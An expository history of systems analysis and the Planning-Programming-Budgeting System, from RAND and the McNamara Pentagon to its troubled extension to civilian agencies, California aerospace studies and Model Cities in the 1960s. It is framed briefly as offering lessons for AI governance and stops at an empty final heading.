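# Defense systems analysis in civilian policy: the record of the 1960s and its lessons for AI governance

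## What was systems analysis, and how well did it work in the Pentagon?

Systems analysis compares alternative ways to reach an objective by their expected costs, effects and risks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute that worked mainly for the United States Air Force, developed it after the Second World War to help choose weapons and forces. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, several of them joined the Pentagon and made the method part of the military budget through the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). PPBS groups spending by purpose, plans it several years ahead and ties it to analysis of alternatives. In 1965 President Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt PPBS too, but they dropped the formal system within about six years.

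Developers and governments now also borrow methods from security work to govern AI, including red teaming (testing a system by having people or programs act as its opponent), threat models (accounts of who or what might do harm, to what, and how) and capability thresholds (levels of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer is to apply stronger safeguards). Any such method may rest on a hidden assumption, an unstated condition it needs in order to work, and applying the method in a new field is a good way to find that condition. Systems analysis had trouble in the Pentagon as well as in civilian policy, so this account starts there.

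### From radar to strategy

Operations research was the wartime forerunner of systems analysis. Scientists worked with the armed forces on tactical problems that came with new equipment, especially radar. They studied how to confuse enemy radar with chaff, how to search for submarines, and where to station destroyers around a convoy. Officers had little experience to go on because the equipment was new. But the mathematics was worth doing because everyone had a fairly good idea of what a better answer would look like.

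The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in December 1945 to keep wartime analysts at work in peacetime, and RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1948. Its analysts had to compare weapons that did not yet exist. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) traces the name "systems analysis" to these first postwar studies. Because the weapons took years to develop, analysts could no longer treat the inputs as known, the objectives as clear or the uncertainties as limited. Both editors worked at RAND and the Air Force paid for the research, but they are candid about what went wrong.

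Around 1950 some of the analysts moved from weapons to national strategy. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon told them that strategy was an art and that the techniques would not carry over. Quade and Boucher thought the skeptics were partly right, because a good deal did carry over, but only after RAND had developed concepts quite different from the earlier ones. The first dispute about whether these methods could be applied to new kinds of problems took place inside defense, well before anyone proposed them for welfare or health.

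The same book uses a household comparison to explain why strategy was harder. A man who wants a washing machine can list the models, decide that capacity is what matters and compare prices. A family that wants to spend more on living better has to choose among a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and most of the work is deciding what it wants.

### The steps of an analysis

An analysis starts from the objective, meaning what the client wants to achieve and how anyone could tell whether it has happened. The client is the person or body the analyst works for, who can act on the result. The analyst then identifies the alternatives, which need not resemble one another. To protect civilians from air attack, for example, a government can dig shelters, shoot down bombers, strike the enemy's forces or threaten retaliation. Strictly, costs are whatever a choice rules out or destroys, not only money.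 Quade and Boucher point out that bystanders' deaths in a guerrilla war should be counted as costs, because they may lead more people to join the guerrillas.

The analyst then needs a model, a simplified representation used to estimate what each alternative would cost and achieve. It can be a set of equations, a computer program, a war game or a plain verbal description. The analyst uses these estimates to rank the alternatives according to a rule called the criterion, then runs sensitivity tests, varying the uncertain assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. It usually does, at least partly, and the analyst repeats the process, often with a different objective.

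M. G. Weiner's teaching example, also in the book, shows how much a result can depend on a single number. Sixty enemy divisions attack a smaller force, which receives fifteen fresh divisions over the first month. Weiner assumes that one aircraft causes 25 casualties each time it flies, so a wing of 75 aircraft flying once a day causes 1,875. Each attacking division also loses about 50 men a day to ground fire, and it leaves the battle when it has lost 30 percent of its men. On these figures, a defender with 25 divisions and three air wings draws level with the attacker on the sixteenth day, and so does a defender with 35 divisions and two wings. The first force costs $21.2 billion and the second $28.8 billion, so choosing the first appears to save $7.6 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the rate at which aircraft replace soldiers depends directly on the figure of 25, which Weiner picked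 arbitrarily from the available range. He invites the reader to criticize the whole example.

### The criterion problem

Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, two economists at RAND, wrote the standard text for defense planners, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). It treated military planning as the efficient use of scarce resources, from the nation's total output down to the choices of the defense departments. The problem most closely associated with Hitch and McKean is how to choose a criterion. Wolf (1979), in *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, found that Hitch and McKean's book had stood up remarkably well, though he listed omissions.

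The criterion is hard to choose because some objectives can't be measured directly. Deterrence, for example, exists only in the enemy's mind. Analysts therefore use a proxy measure, something they can count in place of the objective, such as the number of people a retaliatory strike would kill. Quade and Boucher warn that a force able to inflict 50 percent more casualties does not provide 50 percent more deterrence. It may provide less if it looks so threatening that the enemy decides to strike first.

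They give hypothetical results for three weapon systems that cost the same:

| Expected outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy targets destroyed | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Hours to destroy 50 targets | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| American lives lost (millions) | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Cost to the enemy of halving its losses ($ billions) | 3 | 12 | 180 |

In the early 1950s the rule was to choose the system that destroyed the most targets for the money, which here is C. An analyst who wants to use all four rows could multiply the targets by the natural logarithm of the enemy's cost, then divide by the product of lives and hours. A then scores 80 × ln 3 ÷ (20 × 1), or 4.4, while B scores 5.0 and C scores 3.9, so B wins. With a square root in place of the logarithm, the scores are 6.9, 6.9 and 10.1, and C wins. No fact about missiles favors one formula over the other. A decisionmaker could also reject both formulas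 and choose A, reasoning that 80 targets are threat enough and that C leaves the enemy little choice but to attack. Each of the three systems therefore comes first under some defensible rule.

Choosing the alternative with the highest ratio of effectiveness to cost can favor one that is cheap but inadequate. L. Mendel Rivers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, observed that a rifle costs more than a bow and arrows, and that a beer bottle full of gasoline is cheaper than a hand grenade. He meant this as an attack on cost-effectiveness studies in general, but it is a fair criticism of the ratio. Analysts usually avoid the problem by fixing the budget and asking which alternative does the most, or by fixing the task and asking which costs the least.

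The other standing danger is suboptimization. Nobody can analyze all of national defense at once, so analysts study one part and hold everything else constant. The best answer for that part may damage the whole. Quade and Boucher ask that the criterion for the part be consistent with the criterion for the full problem. This is sound advice but hard to follow, since governments seldom state their larger aims in measurable terms. *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for Congress, describes defense objectives as multiple and partly in conflict.

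### Missiles in the open, missiles in concrete

A hypothetical example shows both the method and its weak point. A government has $2 billion to spend on missiles that must survive an attack in order to threaten retaliation. It can buy 200 unprotected missiles at $10 million each or 100 hardened ones at $20 million each. The criterion for choosing between them is the number of missiles left after the attack.

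| Assumed attack | 200 unprotected | 100 hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10% survive: 20 left | 50% survive: 50 left |
| Lighter | 80% survive: 160 left | 95% survive: 95 left |

Whether hardening is the better choice depends on the assumed attack. It leaves far more surviving missiles under the heavy attack but 65 fewer under the lighter one. In general, the hardened force leaves more survivors only if a hardened missile is more than twice as likely to survive as an unprotected one. That is impossible once more than half of the unprotected missiles survive, however good the hardening is.

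Comparing the forces by expected survivors requires a probability for each attack, and nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate one. If *p* is the chance of the heavy attack, the expected number of survivors is 160 − 140*p* for the unprotected force and 95 − 45*p* for the hardened force, so the hardened force does better only if *p* is above 65/95, about 0.68. A cautious planner who considers only the worst case would choose the hardened missiles, because 50 survive rather than 20. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible mistake would choose the unprotected ones, which at worst leave 30 fewer survivors than the alternative, while the hardened ones could leave 65 fewer. If 40 surviving missiles are enough to deter, the hardened force meets that threshold under both attacks and the unprotected force fails under the heavy one. The criterion problem therefore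 remains even after the analyst acknowledges the uncertainty.

The enemy also influences which row comes true. An opponent who sees 200 missiles standing in the open has a reason to prepare the heavy attack, so the worst case carries more weight than it would in a problem about the weather. In the real debate, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) likewise called for more hardened missiles sooner than the government then planned.

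Quade and Boucher's best general advice is to look for alternatives that do tolerably well across many contingencies. They reprint a parable by D. M. Fort about a farmer who doesn't know what the weather will be. Corn does best in a wet year, oats in a moderate one and wheat in a dry one. Cane yields pretty well in all three but is never the best, so an analyst who reports only the best crop for each kind of weather would leave it out.

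### Two bomber studies

RAND's early work included a celebrated success and a major failure in the choice of criterion. Edwin Paxson led *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* (1950), the first major application of the method and the source of its name. The project needed more computing power than was then available, and it helped push RAND into building a computer. Its recommendations included decoys to help bombers get past enemy defenses. Critics faulted its criterion. Counting targets destroyed per dollar, the usual rule of the period, ignores both the lives of aircrews and what the enemy might do to the bombers before they take off. Quade and Boucher describe those years as a time when analysts built enormous mathematical models to pick out the single optimum system, and they add that RAND soon found defense planning too complicated for that.

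The second study began when RAND was asked for the cheapest way to acquire, build and maintain air bases in foreign countries. Congress had authorized roughly $3.5 billion for air bases for fiscal year 1952, about half of it for bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, thought about the request for several months before he organized a team. He concluded that the client had asked the wrong question. Where the bombers were based would affect the composition, striking power and cost of the entire strategic force, so minimizing the cost of the bases alone was a dangerous suboptimization.

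The 1954 report by Wohlstetter's team contributed to an Air Force decision to keep its bombers in the continental United States and use foreign bases only for refueling and restaging. An Air Force committee later estimated that this saved more than $1 billion in construction. Quade and Boucher consider the bombers' reduced vulnerability the greater gain. This evidence comes from RAND, which did the study, and the Air Force, which paid for it, and no one can test whether the change helped prevent a war. Still, the reasoning holds up without the dollar figure. Wohlstetter did better than Paxson because he asked a better question, which no formal step in the method would have produced, and because the Air Force let him change the question.

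### PPBS under McNamara

By 1960 national security accounted for more than half of all federal spending and just under a tenth of the national product, but the budget process had not kept up. Each service decided what capabilities it needed, estimated how many items that required and sent the list to budget officials, who cut it guided by little more than intuition. In remarks that the U.S. Naval Institute later reprinted, McNamara complained of requirements on paper that bore almost no relation to what the services could buy.

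David Novick, who ran RAND's cost analysis department, had worked out the ideas for a replacement. Hitch took them to the Pentagon in 1961 as McNamara's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, handled the analysis. According to the interviewer's introduction to his *Oral History Transcript* (1968), Enthoven joined RAND in 1956 and the Defense Department in 1960, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis in 1961, and was made Assistant Secretary of Defense in 1965. Jones and McCaffery, in *Recent PPBES Transformation in the Defense Department*, list civilian control of the military among the motives for the new system and say it was operating by 30 June 1964.

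The first part of PPBS was the program structure, which grouped an agency's spending by purpose. The old budget had sorted money by service and type of expense. The new one put the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles beside the Navy's missile submarines, because all of them were ways to retaliate against a nuclear attack and a Secretary might want more of one and less of another. The second part was a five-year plan, which showed what each program would cost after its first year, which was often cheap. The third part was a set of issue papers, each of which compared the costs and likely effects of the alternatives for one decision, such as whether troops in the United States with enough airlift could replace troops stationed abroad.

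The system changed what civilians could argue about. Enthoven explained years later in American Heritage that he and his colleagues had opposed the B-70, a proposed new bomber, mainly because of RAND's earlier studies. Those studies had found that bombers crowded onto a few airfields were easy targets for missiles, and so were more likely to invite an attack than to deter one. Enthoven is hardly a neutral judge of this, but the analysis clearly shaped his advice, and PPBS gave him the position from which to press it.

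### A mixed record at home

Opposition built up quickly. The House Armed Services Committee complained in 1966 of an "almost obsessional dedication to cost-effectiveness", and the OSD Historical Office put its account of 1965 to 1968 under the heading "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term". Quade and Boucher answered that the method's deficiencies appear only when analysts do the work badly or users forget its limits. This defense is hard to test because its supporters can blame any poor result on poor work. Quade and Boucher were more persuasive in denying that calculation had taken over, writing that defense decisions remained full of dogma, service rivalry and horse-trading.

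The usefulness of systems analysis also depended on who was using it and for what. In a paper written in 1963 and 1964, James Schlesinger, who later became Secretary of Defense, argued that central control suits expensive decisions about forces that depend on one another. He thought there was a strong case for leaving people alone on cheap, independent research projects. The blog Acquisition Talk reprints the passage in *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019). Enthoven complained in his 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* that PPBS offered members of Congress more useful information and that some of them did not seem to want it. Acquisition Talk's *Who should make multi-billion dollar decisions?* replies that such condensed figures mean little to people who lack the context behind them, and that short-term political appointees are in much the same position. That is probably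 too hard on the appointees, who, unlike Congress, had Enthoven's staff inside the Pentagon to explain the numbers.

Later reviewers divided along similar lines. A joint working group of the Defense Department and Congress's audit office (GAO 1984) considered PPBS well developed and flexible, with room for improvement. *A Study of the Development of Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS)* credits it with linking missions and budgets somewhat better but calls planning its weakest part. After two decades of PPBS, critics cited by the U.S. Naval Institute still saw chronic cost overruns and strategies that did not match the budgets. Government Executive's *Defense Beat* (1999) attributed the system's survival to the orderly way it lets the department justify its budget to Congress, and in 2003 the Pentagon kept it and added "Execution" to the name. Brookings' *Financing the Fight*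 (2021) judges it a clear improvement on 1950s budgeting but reports complaints that it is too slow for fast-changing technology, an area close to where Schlesinger had expected central control to do badly.

The survival of PPBS is evidence that it is a workable way to assemble a very large budget. It is much weaker evidence that PPBS led the Pentagon to buy better weapons, because no one knows what the Pentagon would have bought without it.

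### Vietnam

The analysts had studied limited wars like Vietnam less than any other part of defense. Quade and Boucher explain that early systems analysis concentrated on strategic bombing and air defense because limited war involved many political and social factors that were hard to quantify. Nuclear war seemed free of such factors, though the analysts later recognized that it was not. RAND published more than 500 reports on Vietnam, but few used operations research. Those that did mostly dealt with narrower military questions, such as border security, close air support and how to interdict supply routes.

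Enthoven maintained that PPBS did not make the strategy. This claim is convenient for him, but it agrees with what he had told a conference of operations researchers by 1964. He said that analysis can find the best way to do a given task, such as hunting submarines in a certain area, but that at the level of national policy it "can only trace out implications of alternative policies." If he was right, though, the most important defense decision of the decade was made without the method that was supposed to inform such decisions.

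The Pentagon still used proxy measures in the Vietnam War. The best known was the count of enemy dead, and others included the amount of rice destroyed. In 1962 McNamara supported a plan to spray herbicide on rice fields in Phu Yen province to starve the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. Averell Harriman of the State Department stopped it by pointing out that it would harm innocent people, but McNamara kept pressing and the program eventually went ahead. In April 1963 he received a report that spraying had destroyed over 700,000 pounds of rice, enough to feed about 1,000 Viet Cong for a year, and that the results were excellent "militarily and technically".

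This calculation did not meet RAND's own standards for systems analysis. It measures an output but doesn't specify an objective. It assumes that rice lost from a field was lost to the guerrillas, though they might have taken someone else's. It also leaves out the harm to the farmers. Five years later, RAND's handbook used harm to bystanders in a guerrilla war as its example of a cost that an analyst must count.

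When RAND examined why the Vietnam War had gone as it had, it studied the organizations that fought it. *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer 1972) examined the institutional constraints on American and South Vietnamese performance. Quade and Boucher had already listed organizational behavior, morale, discipline and tradition among the considerations that lie outside cost-effectiveness and that the decisionmaker has to supply.

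## How and why was it moved into civilian government?

On 25 August 1965, President Johnson told his Cabinet and the heads of government agencies at a White House breakfast to adopt PPBS. Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, listed what the system would let them do: state the nation's goals precisely, pick out the most urgent, find the most effective means at the least cost, see what a program would cost in its second and third years, and measure its performance. Each agency head had to create a central planning staff that answered directly to him. Johnson wanted the fiscal 1968 budget in the new form by the next spring, together with these staffs' first studies. The civilian agencies therefore had about nine months to do what the Pentagon, with a decade of RAND's work to build on, had done in about four years.

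In a White House (1965) memorandum of the same day, Johnson asked the agencies to begin planning their new staffs "at once" and to recruit from inside and outside government. The staffs could not be ready in time for the fiscal 1967 program, so for that year the agencies had to work through task forces that Joseph Califano, Johnson's assistant for domestic policy, had already set up. Detailed instructions followed in October. The Public Interest (1966) reported that in May 1966 all departments and most agencies used PPBS for the first time to submit their spending plans. In his later *Memorandum on the Operation of the Government-Wide Planning, Programing, and Budgeting Systems*, Johnson asked the Budget Director to review each agency's system and report to him every quarter from early 1967.

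The Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the president's budget, led the change and modeled it on the Defense Department's system. Charles Schultze, the Budget Director, relied on Henry Rowen, who had come from RAND, and Califano had served on McNamara's staff. The instructions asked agencies to define "program elements", compare the benefits and costs of alternative programs and predict the whole future budget of "total systems". According to von Hoffman's *Into the Wild Blue Yonder* (2011), a history of housing policy under Johnson, few people outside defense had any idea what these instructions meant. The bureau arranged for leading universities to teach the missing skills in a one-year course, but the first spending plans were due before anyone could finish it. Because nearly all the agencies started together, they could not learn from one another's mistakes.

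### Why Johnson wanted it

Admiration for the missile and space programs was certainly part of the appeal. Johnson said he wanted the government's decision-making to be "as up-to-date as our space-exploring equipment". In May 1965 the presidents of three national associations of local government asked Vice President Humphrey for research centers that would work out "the nature of the good city" and apply atomic, defense and space research to achieving it. In July NASA ordered a study from General Electric, which delivered it in September as *Application of Aerospace Technologies to Urban Community Problems* (Feldman, Gonzalez and Nadel, 1965). These documents show that many people hoped to apply such research to civilian problems, but they are much weaker evidence of how far that hope moved Johnson, who described most of his programs in grand terms and liked to say that he wanted home runs.

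Robert Weaver, who ran the federal housing agency, saw the difficulty ten weeks before the order. He wrote to Humphrey on 16 June that he favored exploring the use of science in cities, but he warned against getting carried away. Systems analysis worked in "closed systems" such as weapons production, he wrote, but people in a city decide for themselves where to live and which services to use, and those decisions could invalidate the analysis's assumptions. Cities also had many political decisionmakers, with different values. He added that the planning and transport studies his own agency had funded neglected social and aesthetic matters that could not be quantified.

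The budget was a more ordinary reason to want better information. On 18 June, in a *Statement by the President to the Cabinet on the Budgetary Situation* (1965), Johnson told his Cabinet that the 1967 budget would need imaginative new programs and also "hard-hitting, tough reforms in existing programs". Schultze had reported plenty of new and expensive ideas. Johnson therefore needed to know which programs worked and what each would cost after its first year, two of the things PPBS was supposed to show him. In August he reminded the agency heads that no system could make decisions for them, "but our judgment is no better than our information". Despite his doubts, Weaver endorsed PPBS for a similar reason, hoping that modern data collection would make urban renewal more effective.

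The historian David Jardini proposes a less public motive. His chapter "Out of the Blue Yonder" (2000) traces the spread of PPBS to a fight over Community Action, a War on Poverty program that paid local organizations to run antipoverty work. The Budget Bureau and the Council of Economic Advisers had seen the program as a way to coordinate services. Veterans of President Kennedy's committee on juvenile delinquency wanted poor people to help run it, because they thought participation would bring the poor out of isolation. McNamara's special assistant, Adam Yarmolinsky, was in line to become deputy head of the antipoverty effort until Southern legislators forced him out over his views on civil rights. The supporters of participation then built a decentralized program on the law's call for "maximum feasible participation" by the poor.

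The first guide to the program suggested that local organizations give residents "meaningful opportunities" to protest against its plans or propose changes, according to a passage by Jardini quoted in *Systems management and the War on Poverty*, a blog post on his chapter. Many organizers thought confrontation was good for people who had never had an outlet for their frustration. The local groups soon caused political trouble around the country, and Johnson insisted that his officials get the program under control. Schultze and Rowen then took Califano a plan to put all the civilian agencies under PPBS. Califano liked it because he thought the agencies were "unsystematic and chaotic and anarchic". McNamara had already shown with the generals and admirals that PPBS could centralize control without a wholesale reorganization.

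Jardini's account explains why these people made the proposal when they did, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Von Hoffman tells the same story but takes it from Jardini, so the second history is not independent confirmation. Neither Johnson's statement nor the memorandum mentions Community Action, though a president would hardly have announced such a purpose. The breadth of the order is harder to explain, because Johnson could have disciplined one troublesome office without changing how every department planned its spending. Pressure on the whole budget would give him a reason to make so broad a change. Most likely, the trouble over Community Action made Johnson readier to accept a system that his budget officials wanted anyway. The motives overlapped in practice, because a budget office that learns more about what an agency is doing also gains power over it.

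Jardini thinks the Defense Department was a poor model for democratic government, whatever the motive for copying it. A program that affects millions of people has to deal with their views on whether it is a good idea, and a chain of command has no obvious place for those views.

### Aerospace firms in California

California had begun its own experiment before Johnson gave his order, and its reasons are much easier to establish. In 1963 and 1964 the Pentagon cut its orders for large missile systems, the mainstay of the state's defense industry. *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (Weidenbaum, 1969) reports that the Defense Department's share of aerospace companies' sales fell from 71 percent in 1963 to 55 percent in 1965. The aircraft companies were wary of commercial markets because they had tried making canoes, midget racing cars and coffins after the Second World War,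 mostly at a loss. But they knew how to sell complicated projects to governments, so civilian agencies looked like better customers.

Governor Edmund "Pat" Brown wanted new work for the companies and their engineers. In late 1964 and early 1965 his administration awarded four contracts of $100,000 each:

| Subject | Firm | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lockheed | Design a statewide system for handling information and plan how to introduce it |
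| Transport | North American Aviation | Draw up a work program for a systems approach to basic transport problems |
| Crime | Aerojet-General | Explore whether systems engineering could be applied to social problems, and recommend a program against crime and delinquency |
| Waste | Aerojet-General | Assess whether the systems approach suited waste management |

Every firm spent more than its fee, which suggests that the firms saw the studies as a way into a new market. Each report they delivered recommended a further program that would cost at least $1 million a year. By April 1969 nobody had funded any of them. Some of this was surely salesmanship, but the state had asked for plans and feasibility studies, and a firm that is paid to draw up a work program can be expected to recommend more work.

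Opinions of the reports were mixed. Weidenbaum listed the common complaints: the data were incomplete or wrong, the firms did not know the existing research, and the recommendations were politically naive. One aerospace company president had said that a system to warn an army of germ warfare was basically no different from one to control juvenile delinquency. The analyst John Gilmore judged the studies successful, and Harold Walt, a state official who dealt with the contracts, valued them for drawing industry's attention to the state's problems, though this was a modest result for work meant to show how to control crime. After spending $440,000 on the studies and related consulting, California received about $1 million in federal money for five more systems studies, and most of that went to defense and space companies.

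The companies did better with narrower tasks. McDonnell-Douglas used a computer to plan classroom space for the St. Louis junior colleges and found that the colleges could make do with 100,000 square feet less than they had intended to build. The problem resembled those of wartime operations research, because the colleges could measure what they wanted and change the building plans themselves.

### Ida Hoos's critique

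Ida Hoos, a sociologist at the Space Sciences Laboratory in Berkeley, followed the California studies firsthand, including a fifth one on welfare. She presented her early findings at a meeting of the American Astronautical Society in Dallas. Her criticism and Weidenbaum's are more credible because NASA, which helped pay for their research, had good reason to hope for favorable findings about the uses of space technology.

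Hoos (1967), in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, found the quality of the studies very uneven. Sanitary engineers could address parts of the waste problem with confidence, and highway engineers had some relevant experience for the transport study. In subjects further from engineering, the firms gave titles such as "demography specialist" to people who had, at best, an undergraduate minor in the field. Some of these teams ignored the experts they had hired as consultants. Hoos thought they mistook their own ignorance for objectivity, and that many of their recommendations were common sense rather than results of the analysis. She also complained more generally that the engineers wanted to collect any data that might one day be useful, without first asking what the system was for or how such files could harm people's privacy.

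Her account of the contracts is the most useful part of the paper. The state could test a rocket part against a specification, but it had none for a good study of crime, so a firm met its obligation by delivering a report on the due date. Officials who had commissioned a weak report had little reason to complain, since criticism would reflect on their own judgment. They could also use a study, whatever its merits, to justify a decision, test public reaction to an idea, or avoid a charge of delay by handing a problem to outside experts. An agency that asked for its own study was safer than one that had a study imposed on it, because it could bury results it disliked.

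Hoos (1968) was harsher a year later. In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, she attributed the California contracts largely to politics and economics, including Brown's wish to improve his image during a re-election fight. She dated that fight to 1964, but the election was in 1966, and Brown lost. She also argued that social systems by their nature resist this kind of analysis. Administrators, recipients and politicians see a welfare system differently, and they disagree about whether its problems include the failures of schools and hospitals. Health and transport problems are never fully solved, so the analyst stops when the money runs out. Analysts also have no formula for weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

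Hoos seldom ties a criticism to a particular report, so readers cannot easily check how typical the bad work was. Her argument about social systems is also weaker than she wanted, because much of it applies to defense. Deterrence is never permanently solved either, and Hoos herself cites Charles Hitch's remark that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives already defined. The difference in working conditions is more informative. Albert Wohlstetter had months to think about the Air Force's question on bases and was allowed to replace it with a better one, while Aerojet-General had about six months to recommend what California should do about crime.

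In 1967 Hoos still accepted that the trouble might be poor workmanship or the early difficulties of a worthwhile approach. But in *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, a chapter of her book on the subject, Hoos (1972) concluded that the techniques were not suited to problems that are "essentially human and social" and showed little promise of improving.

### RAND and the city

RAND also turned to domestic problems. In 1966 it set up a department to compete for work in urban planning and government administration, and it soon took on a large program of studies for New York City. RAND had many competitors. Former employees of RAND and the aircraft companies had founded a firm that was already selling plans to Pittsburgh. General Bernard Schriever, who had run the Air Force's missile development, started a company called Urban Systems Associates and brought in Lockheed, Northrop and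 Raytheon as partners.

Some people at RAND were wary. In June 1966 Frederick Moore, a RAND researcher, advised an audience of operations researchers to stick to small urban problems. Anyone who took on a whole city, he said, would have to decide how much weight to give health against housing, and how to choose between public and private methods. Those decisions would require enormous amounts of data, and collecting it would threaten people's privacy.

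That same month the new Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which Weaver now headed, and the White House science office took almost the opposite approach. They brought nearly 50 outside experts, many from defense and technology firms, to Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for three weeks. The military and NASA had held their own summer studies there. Even Weaver now said that cities needed the kind of technological drive that had produced space vehicles and weapons. But as von Hoffman points out, existing technology had few obvious uses for urban problems, apart from research already under way elsewhere. The transport panel imagined a computer controlling 10,000 vehicles. Almost all the panels asked for large research programs, preferably at think tanks. In 1968 Congress accepted Johnson's proposal for a national center for urban research modeled on RAND, which became the Urban Institute.

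### Model Cities

Congress wrote the same ideas into law with Model Cities. The program began as a proposal to rebuild a few slum neighborhoods completely, with housing, schools, health care and social services planned together, so that other cities could learn from the results. A presidential task force in 1965 recommended that cities compete for the money, as firms competed for research contracts in the space program. It also wanted research into cheaper ways to build. Congress included a provision to encourage new technology through systems analysis and PPBS.

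Before it started, the experiment grew to include far more cities than first planned. A 1964 task force had suggested two or three, and Schultze and Weaver thought Johnson wanted five to ten. Senator Abraham Ribicoff persuaded the 1965 task force that Congress would never fund so few, so it proposed 66. To win votes, the White House then let members of Congress hope for awards in their own districts, and the expected number rose to about 150. Meanwhile, funding fell from the $2.3 billion first proposed to $900 million over two years, or about $6 million a city. This was far too little to transform a slum, and with so many cities involved, nobody was running a controlled trial.

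Johnson signed the act in November 1966. HUD had to coordinate the other federal departments, but the administration's own drafters had removed the federal coordinator and HUD's power to draw on other agencies' funds. Local agencies had to plan comprehensively and let residents take part, while many residents were organizing against city hall. The quarrel over Community Action thus continued in a program whose designers expected it to use systems methods.

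Those methods had little effect on the actual work. Federal officials wrote memoranda about information systems and program planning, while they and the local agencies struggled to use either. HUD could offer the cities little technical help. Some analysts tried to adapt the games that military planners used, and the manual for one such game included this instruction about the players: "Do not let them discuss their real local situation."

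Local groups mostly spent the money on things they already knew they wanted, such as day-care centers, clinics, youth centers and housing repairs. Many residents found these worthwhile. Although nobody had planned it, the new agencies also gave Black and Hispanic professionals a way into local government that existing departments had often denied them. The program ended in 1974, and the federal government carried its flexible funding over into community development block grants.

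## What did the federal agencies do with it, and what lasted?

On 12 October 1965, seven weeks after Johnson's order, the Bureau of the Budget issued Bulletin 66-3, which required 22 departments and agencies to adopt PPBS and encouraged 17 smaller ones to do the same. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a history of federal budget reforms by Congress's audit office, gives the deadlines. Each agency had ten days to name an official in charge and another twenty to choose tentative program categories. It had until 1 February 1966, sixteen weeks after the bulletin, to sort everything it did by purpose into a complete program structure and get its head's approval.

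The program structure had three levels. A category covered activities with a similar broad mission, a subcategory covered a narrower objective, and an element was a specific product that served the objective. In GAO's example, the category is secondary education, the subcategories are college preparation and vocational training, and the elements are buildings, books and teachers. Those elements are wrong, because they are things a school system pays for. Its products would be something like students who finish a vocational course. GAO's auditors made this mistake thirty years later, without the deadline the agencies faced, so it is easy to imagine an agency in 1965 relabeling its old list of expenses as a program structure.

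Each agency then had to prepare three kinds of document. A program memorandum covered one category, compared the costs and effectiveness of the alternatives, and recommended what to do. It had to disclose its assumptions and uncertainties. The program and financial plan showed what the agency intended to accomplish over several years, measured in quantities other than dollars, and compared this with the total national need. Special studies examined single questions in depth. The program and financial plan was modeled on the Pentagon's five-year plan, and the memoranda served much the same purpose as the Pentagon's issue papers.

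### Two budgets

The bureau left one thing alone. Bulletin 66-3 stated that PPBS would not by itself change the form in which agencies asked Congress for money. Congress kept voting on its traditional accounts, so every agency now described its spending in two ways. A hypothetical agency with a budget of $100 million shows the difficulty:

| $ millions | Job training | Disease prevention | Total in account |
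|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Grants | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total for program | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Under PPBS the agency head decides on the program totals in the bottom row, but Congress votes on the account totals in the right-hand column. If Congress cuts salaries by $6 million, its vote doesn't determine which program loses staff. If the agency head wants to move $10 million from prevention to training, someone has to work out how much of that is salaries and how much is grants before the agency can ask for it. A real department had dozens of accounts and programs to reconcile in this way.

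In July 1967 the bureau told agencies to supply a "crosswalk", a table like this one that reconciled the two. A year later, in a commentary that Congress had requested, it conceded that the two-track system was confusing and burdensome. It asked agencies to consider changing their program structures so that they would not need crosswalks. This made administrative sense, but it pushed the program structures back toward the accounts whose defects had been the reason for creating them.

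The division also existed among staff. Harry Havens worked at the Bureau of the Budget and its successor for ten years, and then directed program analysis at GAO. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, recalled that the system's promoters often excluded the existing budget staff and hinted that those staff were not competent to analyze policy and should stick to "counting beans". The promoters thereby lost the help of the people who knew best how an agency got its money, and who had good reason to feel threatened by the new system.

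Congress was even less involved in PPBS. Some members complained that without access to the PPBS documents, they were at a disadvantage in judging agencies' requests. GAO concluded that PPBS faltered in large part because the executive branch had deliberately developed its plans and measures apart from Congress, so the two never agreed on what counted as good performance.

The Treasury had handled Congress very differently when it tracked public works in the 1930s. *Accounting for State Capacity*, published in American Affairs, describes how clerks recorded every payment and contract on a punch card. Every ten days, congressional leaders received a report of about 200 pages drawn from records of some 220,000 projects. In return, the article argues, Congress let the administration choose its own projects. It contrasts this with later reforms that appealed only to technocrats. The comparison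 slightly favors the 1930s system, because counting checks is far easier than estimating what a health program achieves. Still, the Treasury gave members of Congress something they wanted, which PPBS almost entirely failed to do.

### Slow progress

By November 1966 Johnson was complaining to his agency heads that too many of them had been slow to set up the system and had not used it for their main decisions. He urged them to take part personally. A year later agency officials and former Budget Bureau officials told Congress that the work was still going more slowly than they had hoped. Some agencies described themselves as beginners, and others had to build new information systems before they could track spending by program.

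The bureau responded by asking agencies for less. It had at first let them include proposals in their financial plans whether or not their budgets could cover them, so the plans were partly wish lists. Now it limited the plans to activities in the budget. Many program memoranda also lacked an analysis of major alternatives, which was the only thing that distinguished them from ordinary budget justifications. The bureau therefore sharply reduced the number of issues it wanted the memoranda to cover and gave agencies more time.

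The agencies made a real effort to staff PPBS. In the first two years they created almost 900 positions specifically for it and filled almost 400 with new hires. After four years more than 4,500 people had attended training sessions. Even so, the new staff were spread across some twenty civilian agencies, while the Pentagon had several hundred analysts for one department.

### What the surveys found

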